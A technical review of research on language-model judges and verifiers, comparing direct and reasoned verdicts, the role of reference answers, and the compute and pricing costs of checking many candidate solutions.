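The experiment tested only two token limits, so it cannot show how much reasoning is too much. Copying out two answers might take 30 tokens, which exceeds the direct setting's limit but is a tiny fraction of the reasoned setting's. Laddha and colleagues leave limits such as 64, 256 and 1,024 tokens to future work.

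The most important limitation is that a program labelled each solution correct or incorrect by comparing its final answer with the reference. If a student reached the right number through two errors that cancelled out, a judge that found the errors and rejected the solution would score lower than one that accepted it without reading the steps. Careful checking of the reasoning could therefore hardly raise a judge's score and could easily lower it. The results are good evidence that capable small judges need little deliberation to match answers in mathematics, but they don't test whether deliberation helps a judge find mistakes.

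### Larger and specially trained judges

Chen and colleagues compared the modes in GPT-4o, a much stronger judge, and found almost no difference. On their main test set of 6,122 answers, reasoning raised its accuracy from 96.39% to 96.95%, a gain of about 34 answers. On 6,468 answers from other benchmarks and a wider range of models, reasoning lowered its accuracy from 96.18% to 95.92%, a loss of about 17. People had checked all the labels in both sets, so the mislabelling that may affect HellaSwag is less of a concern.

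Chen and colleagues suggest that training a judge is more worthwhile than asking it to reason. They trained verifiers on about 43,000 labelled examples to answer directly. One with 3 billion parameters scored 97.27% and 96.23% on the two sets, slightly above GPT-4o with or without reasoning. The second set is the fairer comparison because the first resembles the training data, and on the second the verifier beat GPT-4o's direct verdicts by only 0.05 points.

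Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested these verifiers on 3,989 university-level and competition questions with human labels. Their benchmark is also called *VerifyBench* but is separate from Yan's. They kept the prompt and temperature fixed and changed only the judge's output limit, from 8 tokens to about 4,000. This controls for more than *SLMJury* does, but it didn't end up comparing direct and reasoned verdicts, because the judges didn't switch between them when the limit changed. The Qwen2.5 judges gave short verdicts under either limit, and Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy moved by less than a point in every subject. The Qwen3 judges reasoned under either limit, so they gave no valid verdict in 8 tokens.

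Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B scored 91.1% with reasoning, about the same as the 91.0% that Chen's 9-billion-parameter verifier scored without it. The larger Qwen3-32B scored only 84.7%, even with reasoning.

Training appears even more valuable on harder comparisons. To build a test set, Liu, Liu and colleagues had three Qwen2.5 models give direct verdicts on more than a million solutions, then discarded the cases on which all three agreed. DeepSeek-V3 judged the rest several times with written reasoning, and people labelled most of the cases still in dispute. On this test, GPT-4.1 scored 81.1% with direct verdicts. CompassVerifier, also answering directly, scored 85.0% with 3 billion parameters and 90.8% with 32 billion. The selection put the Qwen2.5 models at a disadvantage, and they scored between 57% and 67%. None of the judges were run with reasoning, so the results don't show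 whether it would have closed the gap with CompassVerifier.

### Rewards for training

Reference answers are common in reinforcement learning, where a judge may have to score many attempts and slow verdicts delay the rest of training. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to output only whether an answer matches the reference. They trained it on 160,000 direct verdicts from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B.

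The judge received only the last line of each solution, so earlier steps could not mislead it. But hiding the steps can also lower accuracy. When Li and colleagues gave Chen's 9-billion-parameter verifier only the extracted final answer, its accuracy was 89.1%, about two points lower than with the full solution. An answer such as "x = 3" may be hard to interpret without the line that defines x.

Su and colleagues used the judge to train a model on school mathematics. With one training method, the model reached 63.0% with rewards from the judge, 61.6% with rewards from Qwen2.5-72B and 58.5% with rewards from a rule-based program. In a longer run with 100,000 examples, the model trained on rule-based rewards peaked at 63.1% and then fell to 51.7%, while the one trained with the judge reached 65.0%. Liu, Liu and colleagues also got better training results with CompassVerifier than with Math-Verify.

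Su and colleagues' figures are somewhat circular. Qwen2.5-72B supplied the verdicts that trained the judge and also graded the final models, so those models may have learned to write answers that it tends to accept. Its verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's, which makes this less worrying, although Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o could share a weakness.

Su and colleagues call it an open question how much written reasoning a judge needs to tell whether an answer matches a reference, particularly when the judge reads only the solution's conclusion. They cite the team behind the reasoning model Kimi k1.5, who found reasoning useful even with a reference. They show with their own judge that direct verdicts can be accurate enough to train on. But they did not train a version that reasons first, so they did not test whether reasoning would improve the verdicts or whether better verdicts would lead to a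 better model.

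## Judging a solution without a known answer

When no reference answer is available, the verifier has to find the error itself. The direct classifier trained by Zhang and colleagues scored the streaming-bundle solution as almost certainly correct, while their reasoning verifier gave it an average score of 0.0015 over 32 written checks. One confident "Yes" would have raised that average to about 0.03, so every check must have rejected the solution.

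The reasoning verifier was less reliable on another of their examples. Carol spends four hours writing a song, two hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it. The candidate solution correctly adds these up to 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 by 7.5 and concludes that editing took 12% of the time instead of 20%. The classifier scored this solution 0.84. The reasoning verifier scored it 0.25, which is what 8 acceptances in 32 checks would produce, so a single written check would have passed it about one time in four. The check that Zhang and colleagues print does reject the solution, but it also marks the correct total of 7.5 hours as an error, on the mistaken grounds that the solution hadn't converted minutes to hours.

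### What 32 written checks added

Zhang and colleagues' 2024 study is still one of the few to compare direct and reasoned verdicts on whether a single solution is correct, though it used Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, which are weak by current standards. Across the study's tasks, the one-token verifier chose among candidates about as well as the classifier or slightly better, and the reasoning verifier chose substantially better than the one-token verifier.

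With the reasoning verifier choosing, accuracy rose from 5% to 45.3% on two word puzzles, from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K, and from 28% to 44.6% on MATH. Those gains are relative to using no verifier, so they include whatever a direct verifier would have achieved. The results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, separate the two contributions better, if the classifier stands in for the one-token verifier:

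| MMLU subject | No verifier | Classifier | Reasoned, 32 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the improvement came from having a verifier at all. Reasoning added 0.5 to 3.5 points, with larger gains on the harder subjects. All the verifiers had trained only on school-level problems, so the harder subjects also tested how well each method transferred.

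The reasoning verifier had two advantages besides reasoning. It judged each solution 32 times, while the direct verifiers judged it once. Repetition can't fully explain its better results, because on college mathematics even a single written check could beat the classifier. The reasoning verifier also learned from critiques that located the errors, while the direct verifiers learned only from labels. A model that had seen a correct solution wrote the critiques for GSM8K, and a program wrote error-free critiques for the word puzzles.

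Training seems to have mattered more than reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model than any of the Gemma verifiers, without training it for the task. They prompted it to write 32 critiques of each solution, but it was still worse at choosing solutions than the trained one-token verifier.

### Choosing the better of two answers

Most later comparisons ask a judge which of two responses is better. Jayarao and colleagues, in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, with thinking on and off and each pair shown in both orders. Averaged over the benchmark's four categories, thinking raised the accuracy of every model by 10 to 11 points, but the gain depended heavily on the category:

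| Category | 1.7B, off | 1.7B, thinking | 4B, off | 4B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.5% | 93.0% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 46.6% | 60.1% | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 71.6% | 71.7% | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 65.8% | 86.9% | 77.1% | 96.1% |

The judge's accuracy on mathematics and code improved partly because it became less sensitive to the order of the responses. For the reasoning pairs in a sample, the 4B judge preferred the same response in both orders 76% of the time without thinking and 96% with thinking. A judge that changes its preference when the order changes must be wrong in one of the two orders, so its accuracy on those pairs is 50%.

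For safety, giving the judge a written rubric worked better than letting it reason step by step. The rubric defined a proper refusal and penalised refusing harmless requests. With it, the 4B judge scored 95.3% without step-by-step reasoning. The rubric supplied a policy that the judge couldn't have inferred from the two responses.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* repeats the comparison with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks of this kind, as groundwork for a system that decides when to use reasoning. The largest gains were again in mathematics and coding, while reasoning did little for safety and knowledge questions and sometimes lowered accuracy. On factual recall, the two modes usually agreed. The potential gain from choosing the better mode for each pair shrank as the models grew, because the larger judges were already more accurate without reasoning. The models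 span only a small range of sizes, so these results don't show whether the gain disappears in much stronger models.

Consistency is easier to measure than accuracy because it needs no correct labels. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had 13 models compare every pair in both orders. The judges normally explained themselves before choosing, and most became less consistent when told to give only the verdict. This happened both on easy pairs, written by models of very different ability, and on hard pairs, written by a single strong model. On the hard pairs, Qwen3-30B's consistency worsened by 52%, but a few of the strongest judges, including DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved.

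A judge can be consistently wrong, so these results are only indirect evidence about accuracy. Still, on questions with known preference labels, the judges that contradicted themselves more made more errors (rank correlation about 0.88). Feng and colleagues also found that inconsistency fell by 16% when a judge wrote one set of criteria for each question and applied it to every pair. Reasoning may therefore help a judge partly by letting it settle on criteria, which a verifier of mathematical solutions hardly needs to do.

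### Separating the writing from everything else

Turning reasoning on usually changes the prompt, the output format and the token limit too. Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, varied these separately. They showed judges simple animations, such as three cups changing places with an object hidden under one, and had them choose between two written accounts of where the object had been at every stage. Only one account was true, so this tests correctness, although the judge compares two candidates instead of accepting or rejecting one.

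For each pair of accounts, Weng and Huang made two videos with the same start and end but different events in between. Each account was true of a different video. A judge succeeded only if it chose the correct account for both videos. Guessing separately on each would succeed 25% of the time, and giving the same answer to both would always fail.

| Judge | Direct | Eight-token answer | Reasoned |
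|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 9.2% | 15.8% | 100.0% |
| GLM-4.5V | 9.2% | 7.5% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 5.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% |
| Molmo2-8B | 1.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% |

The direct scores are below chance because the judges usually chose the same account for both videos. Having them write an answer of up to eight tokens, instead of reading the probabilities of the two options, made little difference. The reasoning prompt described a procedure for checking the accounts, but removing that description changed the results by at most 7.5 points. When Weng and Huang stopped the reasoning early and read off an answer, three of the judges scored below 20% after 64 tokens and 62–84% after 256. The gain therefore came from the written reasoning itself. Even with reasoning, Molmo2-8B scored only at chance.

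They then replaced the video with text to find out where the direct verdicts went wrong. Given the starting position and a list of the events, the judges still succeeded only 10–12.5% of the time without reasoning. Given the true position after every event, all four succeeded every time. Without writing out their reasoning, the judges could match an account to a known sequence of positions, but they could not work out that sequence from the events.

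The benefit disappeared on 400 natural videos, where a judge first had to find the relevant event. Reasoning brought no significant gain for any of the four judges. When the false option denied that the event happened, reasoning lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy from 66.6% to 43.1% and InternVL3.5-38B's from 86.5% to 63.6%. In 396 of the 440 wrong answers reviewed, Qwen had concluded after reasoning that the event never happened. A judge that misses something in the video can reason correctly from what it saw and still choose the denial.

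InternVL's high direct score is less impressive than it looks, because the model scored 74.6% on the same questions without the video. It could apparently use the wording to identify which statement was more likely to be false. A verifier of mathematical solutions could similarly learn what wrong solutions tend to look like, but this would stop working once the solutions changed.

### Why written steps can help

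The usual theoretical explanation is that a model's depth limits the sequential computation behind a direct verdict. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. It can do many operations in parallel within a layer, but an operation that depends on another's result has to wait for a later layer. If a model has L layers, a direct verdict can rest on a chain of only about L dependent stages, however long the solution is.

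Writing removes this limit because each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer. The model can work out that the object is under the left cup, write that down, and start the next calculation from there. After a model with L layers has written T tokens, the longest possible chain of calculations has about L × (T + 1) stages. With 60 layers and 200 written tokens, that is roughly 12,000 stages instead of 60.

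Some long calculations do not need a long chain of dependent steps. Adding 64 numbers one at a time takes 63 steps in sequence, but adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, takes six rounds. A sequence of cup swaps can be combined in the same way. The limit on depth matters only when no such shortcut exists or the model hasn't learned to use it.

Weng and Huang's result fits this explanation only loosely. Their judges failed at the kind of task it describes, in which each state depends on the one before. But the videos had only four or six events, and models of this size have dozens of layers, which should have been enough to follow them. The direct verdicts probably failed because the models had not learned to track positions internally, not because their architecture made it impossible. If so, training might improve direct verdicts on problems of this length, though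 not on arbitrarily long ones.

### Whether checking needs as many steps as solving

A verifier may not need a long chain of steps to judge a solution, even when a solver needs one to produce it. This is an inference from the form of a written solution, and none of these experiments was designed to test it.

Suppose a solution has n lines and line i takes dᵢ dependent operations to work out. The solver needs the result of each line before it can start the next, so its chain has length:

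d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

The verifier has all the lines in front of it. To check line 7, it can take line 6 as given, even if line 6 later turns out to be wrong, because a separate check will catch that. It can therefore check every line at once, and its chain is only as long as the hardest line plus a few operations to combine the results:

max(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ) + combining

If a solution has 20 lines and each line takes five operations, the solver has to do 100 operations in sequence, while the verifier has to do about ten in sequence. On this view, the verifier does not have to write out the intermediate results again because the solution's chain of thought already contains them.

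Solving a Sudoku can take a long search, but checking a finished grid only requires looking at 27 rows, columns and boxes, each independently. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found that verifiers helped most on a group of tasks that included Sudoku and a logic puzzle that is also easier to check than to solve. But their verifiers all reasoned before answering, so the result doesn't show that a direct verdict would have been enough.

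Two experiments suggest that current models make poor use of this shortcut. In Weng and Huang's test, each account gave the object's position at every stage. A judge with the list of events could have checked each move separately, yet direct verdicts almost always failed. In Zhang and colleagues' word puzzles, a verifier can check that a list is in alphabetical order just by comparing neighbouring words, and can make all the comparisons at once. The verifier that wrote out the comparisons one by one still chose much better than the one-token verifier, and nearly as well as a perfect verifier would have. However, Zhang and colleagues trained both verifiers on lists of up to four words and tested them on longer ones, so the one-token verifier may have learned a method that worked only for short lists.

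Checking lines separately also misses errors that don't belong to any one line, such as the faulty plan in the duck-egg solution. Skipped steps cause a related difficulty because the verifier has to reconstruct them.

### The problem, the solver and the verifier

A verifier that reasons can still be unreliable, and its reliability depends on what it is checking. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's solutions to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. Every verifier wrote an explanation before judging the solution correct or incorrect.

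Verifiers accepted a larger share of correct solutions (the true positive rate) as the problems got easier, but their true negative rate showed no clear trend. In Zhou and colleagues' case studies, verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, which may be one reason. On a hard problem, they were more likely to get a wrong answer and reject a correct solution. A reasoned verdict reached this way is in effect another attempt at the problem, so it can't be much more reliable than the verifier's own solutions.

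The solver's strength mainly affected the true negative rate, the share of wrong solutions that the verifier rejects. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. According to Zhou and colleagues, weak solvers tend to contradict themselves, while strong ones make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

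The choice of solver limits what older results can show. Zhang and colleagues tested their verifiers on GSM8K solutions written by Gemini 1.0 Pro, which made mistakes such as overlooking "each" or mixing minutes with hours. Current models make fewer mistakes of this kind, and their remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to find. Reasoning could help more with these errors, because a verifier won't spot them at a glance, or less, because the verifier's reasoning may go wrong in the same place as the solver's.

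Zhou and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B as verifiers in thinking mode, which produces longer reasoning. Unlike the ordinary verifiers, these became better at rejecting wrong solutions as the problems got easier, but they still caught a smaller share of the errors made by stronger solvers than of those made by weaker ones.

Lu and colleagues examined how the solver and verifier are related. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured what they call verifier gain:

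gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct

The stricter verifier in the first section raised the share of correct solutions from 70% to about 93%, a gain of about 23 points. A system would get this improvement if it sampled new solutions until the verifier accepted one, with no limit on attempts.

Gains were smallest when a model checked its own solutions, somewhat larger when it checked those of another model in its family, and largest when it checked those of a model from a different family. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes. Training a model to reason made it a better solver and a better judge of unrelated models' solutions, but also more likely to accept its own errors.

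One explanation is that these models have already checked their work. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that missed an error in its first check is likely to miss it again. The phrases don't prove that a model checked anything, but the model families that used them most also gained least from judging their own solutions.

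The result of comparing direct and reasoned verdicts could therefore depend on who wrote the solutions. Reasoning may seem nearly useless when a model judges its own solutions, because the model repeats its original mistake, but it might help the same model far more with solutions it didn't write.

Verifiers also helped more on mathematics and logic than on questions about science, society or common sense. Lu and colleagues point out that checking a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as recalling it. A verifier that doesn't know the date of a treaty can't work it out by reasoning, though it can redo a multiplication. This is consistent with the small effect of reasoning on knowledge questions in *Reasoning Is Not Free*.

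### Why a known answer changes the result

When judges have no reference answer, reasoning helps most on mathematics. In *SLMJury*, however, most judges were more accurate on mathematics when they gave direct verdicts. The two findings are compatible because the judges in *SLMJury* had the reference answer. They didn't need to do the calculation themselves, so reasoning had little to add, and it gave them a chance to be persuaded by the student's steps.

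Weng and Huang's text experiment shows the same change within a single set of judges, who gave direct verdicts on the same accounts in both cases. The verdicts nearly always failed when the judges had only the list of events, and never failed when they had the true sequence of positions, which works like a full reference solution.

Jayarao and colleagues found a weaker version of the effect in mathematics and code. They gave judges that weren't using thinking a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 4B judge's accuracy on reasoning pairs rose from 77.1% to 85.7%. This gain was a little under half of what thinking produced without a reference. The 1.7B judge gained about as much, while the 0.6B judge gained nothing. Claude's answers could be wrong, so verified answers might have closed more of the gap between judging with and without thinking.

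Whether reasoning helps a verifier in mathematics therefore depends on the task. Reasoning helps when the verdict depends on a result that the prompt doesn't contain but the verifier can work out. When the prompt already contains the result, as in *SLMJury*, reasoning adds little and can mislead. It also adds little when the verifier can't work the result out, as with an unfamiliar fact or an event it missed in a video. If this account is right, reasoning should help even with a reference when the comparison itself takes calculation, such as deciding whether two long algebraic expressions are equal.

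Differences in scoring may have widened the contrast, because *SLMJury* marked a judge wrong for rejecting a flawed solution with the right final answer. Zhou and colleagues also used final answers as labels, but their verifiers had no reference answer to compare against, so to do well they had to examine the solution or solve the problem themselves.

A solution's steps can still persuade a verifier that has no reference answer, as Qwen2.5-72B's record with Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions suggests. A verifier with a reference can avoid this by looking only at the final answer, but one without a reference has to either work through the steps that might mislead it or solve the problem itself and risk making a mistake.

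## What verification costs when it is run many times

A system that samples 32 candidates must generate at least 32 written checks if its verifier reasons before giving a verdict. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how much a majority vote would improve with the same amount.

### Reading and writing

A language model can read all the tokens in a prompt in parallel, in one pass, but it has to write one token at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it. Reading and writing take about the same arithmetic per token, roughly two operations per parameter. However, the hardware has to fetch the model's weights from memory on every pass, which means one fetch for the whole prompt and another for each token written. A reasoned verdict therefore needs many more fetches than a direct one, because it is mostly writing, while a direct verdict is almost all reading.

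Montgomery and colleagues timed the writing and scoring of solutions on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. A 32-billion-parameter model took 1,434 seconds to write 32 solutions to a problem from the 2025 AIME, and a 1.5-billion-parameter direct verifier took 1.66 seconds to read and score them. Dividing their estimates of the number of operations by these times gives about 14 trillion operations per second for writing and 247 trillion for reading. The chip therefore did about 18 times as much arithmetic per second when reading, though the difference in model size may account for some of this.

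A chip can also generate several texts at once, so waiting time doesn't rise in proportion to the amount of text. Two written checks of one solution took 552 seconds, while eight checks, two for each of four solutions, took 657 seconds. A few extra checks may therefore add little waiting time, but they still use computation that someone has to pay for.

### A formula for the total

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, give a simple way to add up the cost. Suppose a model writes S solutions and then V checks of each, and that a check is λ times as long as a solution. If one solution costs 1, the total is:

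C(S, V) = S(1 + λV)

When λ = 1, this equals the earlier count of N(1 + M) texts. A majority vote has no checks, so its total is S.

If each check takes twice as much compute as generating a solution (λ = 2), generating four solutions and checking each one 32 times takes 4 × (1 + 64) = 260 units of compute. The same compute could generate 260 solutions and take a vote among them. A comparison that gives both methods four solutions therefore ignores the checks, which account for more than 98% of the verifier method's compute.

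The formula applies when the same model generates and verifies the solutions. If the verifier is a different size, λ has to be multiplied by the ratio of the verifier's size to the generator's. The formula also leaves out the compute used to read the solution. This hardly matters when the same solution gets many long checks, because the model can store its processing of the solution and reuse it for each check. It matters more for a direct verdict, where reading takes nearly all the compute.

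### Prices

Companies that sell access to models usually charge more for each token a model writes than for each token it reads. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a study of coding agents, output made up 3.6% of the tokens in low-effort runs but 53.6% of the spending. Those figures imply that Kimi K3, the model used, cost five times as much per token to write text as to read new text.

Suppose the ratio is four. Measured in input tokens, a verdict then costs:

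cost = prompt tokens + 4 × output tokens

The prompt contains the problem, the solution and the instructions.

| Length of the verdict | Cost with a 1,000-token prompt | Cost with a 5,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 1,040 | 5,040 |
| 1,000 tokens | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| 8,192 tokens | 33,768 | 37,768 |

With the shorter prompt, the ten-token verdict is about 32 times cheaper than the longest verdict but only about five times cheaper than the 1,000-token one. With the longer prompt, it is 7.5 times cheaper than the longest and 1.8 times cheaper than the 1,000-token one. The saving would reach about 800 times, the ratio between the two limits in *SLMJury* (8,192 and 10 tokens), only if the prompt were free and the verifier always used its full allowance.

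A one-word verdict can still be expensive if the model reasons first, because thinking tokens are billed even when the user doesn't see them. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that thinking tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost in runs with reasoning turned on, and over 99% in several.

Some providers charge less for text that the model has recently read, which helps when a verifier checks the same solution repeatedly. The Kimi K3 figures imply that such text costs a tenth of the normal input price. At those prices, if a verifier runs 32 checks with the same 1,000-token prompt and writes 1,000 tokens in each, the discount would cut the total cost by only about 15%, because most of the money goes on the tokens the verifier writes.

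The relative cost of a direct verdict also depends on how much the solver writes. With output again priced at four times input, reading a 100-token problem and writing only a 900-token solution costs as much as 3,700 input tokens, and a direct verdict from the same model adds 28%. If the solver also writes 9,100 tokens of reasoning that the verifier doesn't read, the solution costs as much as 40,100 input tokens, and the verdict adds under 3%. Leaving out that reasoning doesn't necessarily make the verdict less accurate. When Montgomery and colleagues also gave their direct verifier the solver's reasoning, the verifier became less accurate under every selection method they tried.

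### What reasoned checks had to beat

Singhi and colleagues used their formula to compare reasoned checks with a majority vote. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B solved 128 problems from MATH, and a version of the same model trained on critiques by GPT-4o checked the solutions. They allowed 1,024 tokens for a solution and 2,048 for a check, so they set λ to 2.

With 32 checks per solution, the verifier matched the vote using a quarter as many solutions. Once Singhi and colleagues counted the checks, it needed eight times as much computation to match the vote. To beat the vote's best result by 3.8%, it needed 128 times as much. They repeated the comparison with other models and problems:

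| Model and problems | Compute needed to match the vote | Compute needed for a gain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times | nearly double |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA | not given | 256 times | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

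Some of these gains are tiny. 2.5% of the 64 GPQA questions is fewer than two questions, and 2.5% of the 30 AIME problems is less than one.

The large multiples can also mislead. In the main experiment, voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so more votes would not have produced the additional 3.8%. Of the two methods, only reasoned checks could produce it, although they took a great deal of compute.

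The verifier helped most on hard problems, probably because the majority answer is usually already right on easy ones. On the hardest level of MATH, the verifier's success rate was up to 30% higher, in relative terms, than that of majority voting.

Better verifiers also need less computation. The trained verifier matched an untrained one's accuracy with up to 16 times less computation. QwQ-32B, the only model in the table trained to reason at length, had the smallest multiples. Singhi and colleagues expect reasoned checking to become more efficient as models get better at it. The multiples for the older Llama and Qwen models are therefore a poor guide to how much computation a current model would need.

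For systems that use reasoned checks, Singhi and colleagues worked out how to divide a compute budget, C, between generating solutions and checking them. The best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the compute, a system should therefore sample about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each about 2.5 times as often. They summarise this as scaling solutions 1.5 to 2 times faster than checks.

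### Direct and reasoned checks on the same budget

Unlike Singhi and colleagues, Montgomery and colleagues tested direct verdicts, comparing them with one of the strongest reasoning verifiers of the time. Shi and Jin (2025) had trained that verifier by reinforcement learning in *Heimdall*, raising its accuracy in judging AIME 2024 solutions from 62.5% to 94.5% as its checks grew longer.

For 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem, Montgomery and colleagues estimated these average costs:

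| Task | Operations | Share of the cost of generating |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 100% |
| Check each one directly | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2% |
| Check each one once with Heimdall | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | 155% |

Heimdall used about 76 times as much computation as the direct verifier, but it is also roughly twenty times larger, with 32 billion parameters to the direct verifier's 1.5 billion. If computation rises in proportion to model size, a 32-billion-parameter direct verifier would have used around 8.7 × 10¹⁵ operations, over 40% of the computation used to generate the solutions. Heimdall would have used less than four times as much as that larger direct verifier. Most of the 76-fold gap therefore comes from using a small model rather than from skipping the reasoning. Model size and reasoning are connected in practice, since a small model can give useful direct scores but might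 not write useful critiques. Montgomery and colleagues did not test whether it could.

### Turning scores into a choice

What a system gains from cheap scores depends on how it uses them. Montgomery and colleagues compared self-consistency and best-of-N with two hybrid rules that combine votes and scores:

- Weighted self-consistency adds up the scores of all the candidates with the same answer and picks the largest total.
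- The pessimistic rule, which comes from Shi and Jin, averages the scores for each answer and subtracts a penalty if few candidates reached it.

For direct scores, the pessimistic rule gives each answer the value:

average score − α × ln N / (n + 1)

N is the number of candidates, n is the number that reached this answer, and α sets the size of the penalty. At α = 0 only the average score counts, and as α grows the rule turns into a majority vote. Montgomery and colleagues used α = 0.5.

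Suppose five candidates give three different answers, one shared by three candidates and the other two given by one candidate each. Since ln 5 ≈ 1.61, the penalty is 0.5 × 1.61 / 4 = 0.20 for the shared answer and 0.5 × 1.61 / 2 = 0.40 for each of the others.

| Answer | Scores | Votes | Total score | Highest score | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 | 3 | 1.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
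| 15 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Self-consistency and the weighted vote pick 12, while best-of-N and the pessimistic rule pick 15. The pessimistic rule would switch to 12 if α were above about 0.87 or the score for 15 were below about 0.80.

In a larger pool of 32 candidates, the penalty for an answer that only one of them reached would be 0.87, which would reduce a score of 0.95 to 0.08. A solution whose answer no other candidate shares would then hardly ever win, whether it is correct or is wrong with an inflated score.

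With 32 candidates from the same 32-billion-parameter solver, the four rules gave these results:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Self-consistency | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-N | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted self-consistency | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic rule | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

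Best-of-N did worse than a plain vote on all three mathematics benchmarks, while the two hybrid rules beat the vote by 0.5 to 2.5 points on each. These gains took only two per cent more computation, less than the vote would have needed to generate one more candidate.

Montgomery and colleagues then compared the hybrids with Heimdall on AIME 2025. When Heimdall checked each solution once, the hybrids did better at every budget tested, up to 128 candidates. When it checked each solution twice, its reasoned checking did better above 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. By the estimates above, that is enough computation for about 34 candidates with direct scores, or for eight or nine that Heimdall has checked twice. Measured by waiting time, Heimdall did better above 22.5 minutes on one chip.

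Below the crossover, the hybrids' lead was sometimes large, reaching 15.3% at 13.8 minutes. Montgomery and colleagues describe budgets in that range as the practical ones. That is fair for routine questions, but someone with an important problem might be willing to run 34 attempts, and above that point written checks did better in their own results. The crossover was also measured with only one solver, on one contest of 30 problems.

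Shi and Jin's results suggest that checking many solutions many times can raise accuracy above the limit of majority voting. On AIME 2025, with the same solver, majority voting levelled off at 70%. Heimdall reached 83.3% with 256 solutions and 64 checks of each, which takes 16,640 generated texts per problem. A much smaller budget, 16 times the compute of a single attempt, raised accuracy from 54.2% to 70.0%.

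Running many checks also makes it easier to trust an answer that only one solution reaches. In Shi and Jin's version of the pessimistic rule, the penalty shrinks as the number of checks grows, and they set α to 0.1. With 256 solutions and 64 checks, the penalty for an answer that appears once is only about 0.015. On four of the 30 problems, just one of the 256 solutions was correct, so a majority vote would have failed on all four. Heimdall found the correct solution on one of them.

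### Why more candidates can make the choice worse

In Cobbe and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell beyond about 400 candidates, and a simple calculation shows how this can happen with best-of-N. Suppose a verifier gives 2% of wrong solutions a higher score than any correct one. If the pool contains W wrong solutions, the chance that at least one of them comes out on top is:

1 − 0.98^W

The chance that the verifier gives a mistakenly high score to at least one wrong solution is 8% with four wrong solutions, 48% with 32 and 92% with 128. Extra candidates help at first because they make the pool more likely to contain a correct solution. Once it nearly always contains one, more candidates mostly add chances for such an error. A vote is safer because one mistaken high score can't outweigh many candidates that agree.

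A verifier that only accepts or rejects has a different limit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted candidates. Let a be the chance that a candidate is correct and accepted, and b the chance that it is wrong and accepted. With N candidates for one problem:

chance of success = a / (a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^N]

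The first factor is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, which doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, which approaches 1 as N grows.

The stricter verifier from the first section accepts 61% of correct solutions and rejects 90% of wrong ones. For a problem that the solver gets right 10% of the time, a is 0.061 and b is 0.09. The chance of success is about 30% with eight candidates and 40% with 32, and adding more candidates does not raise it further. Yet a pool of 32 contains a correct solution 97% of the time.

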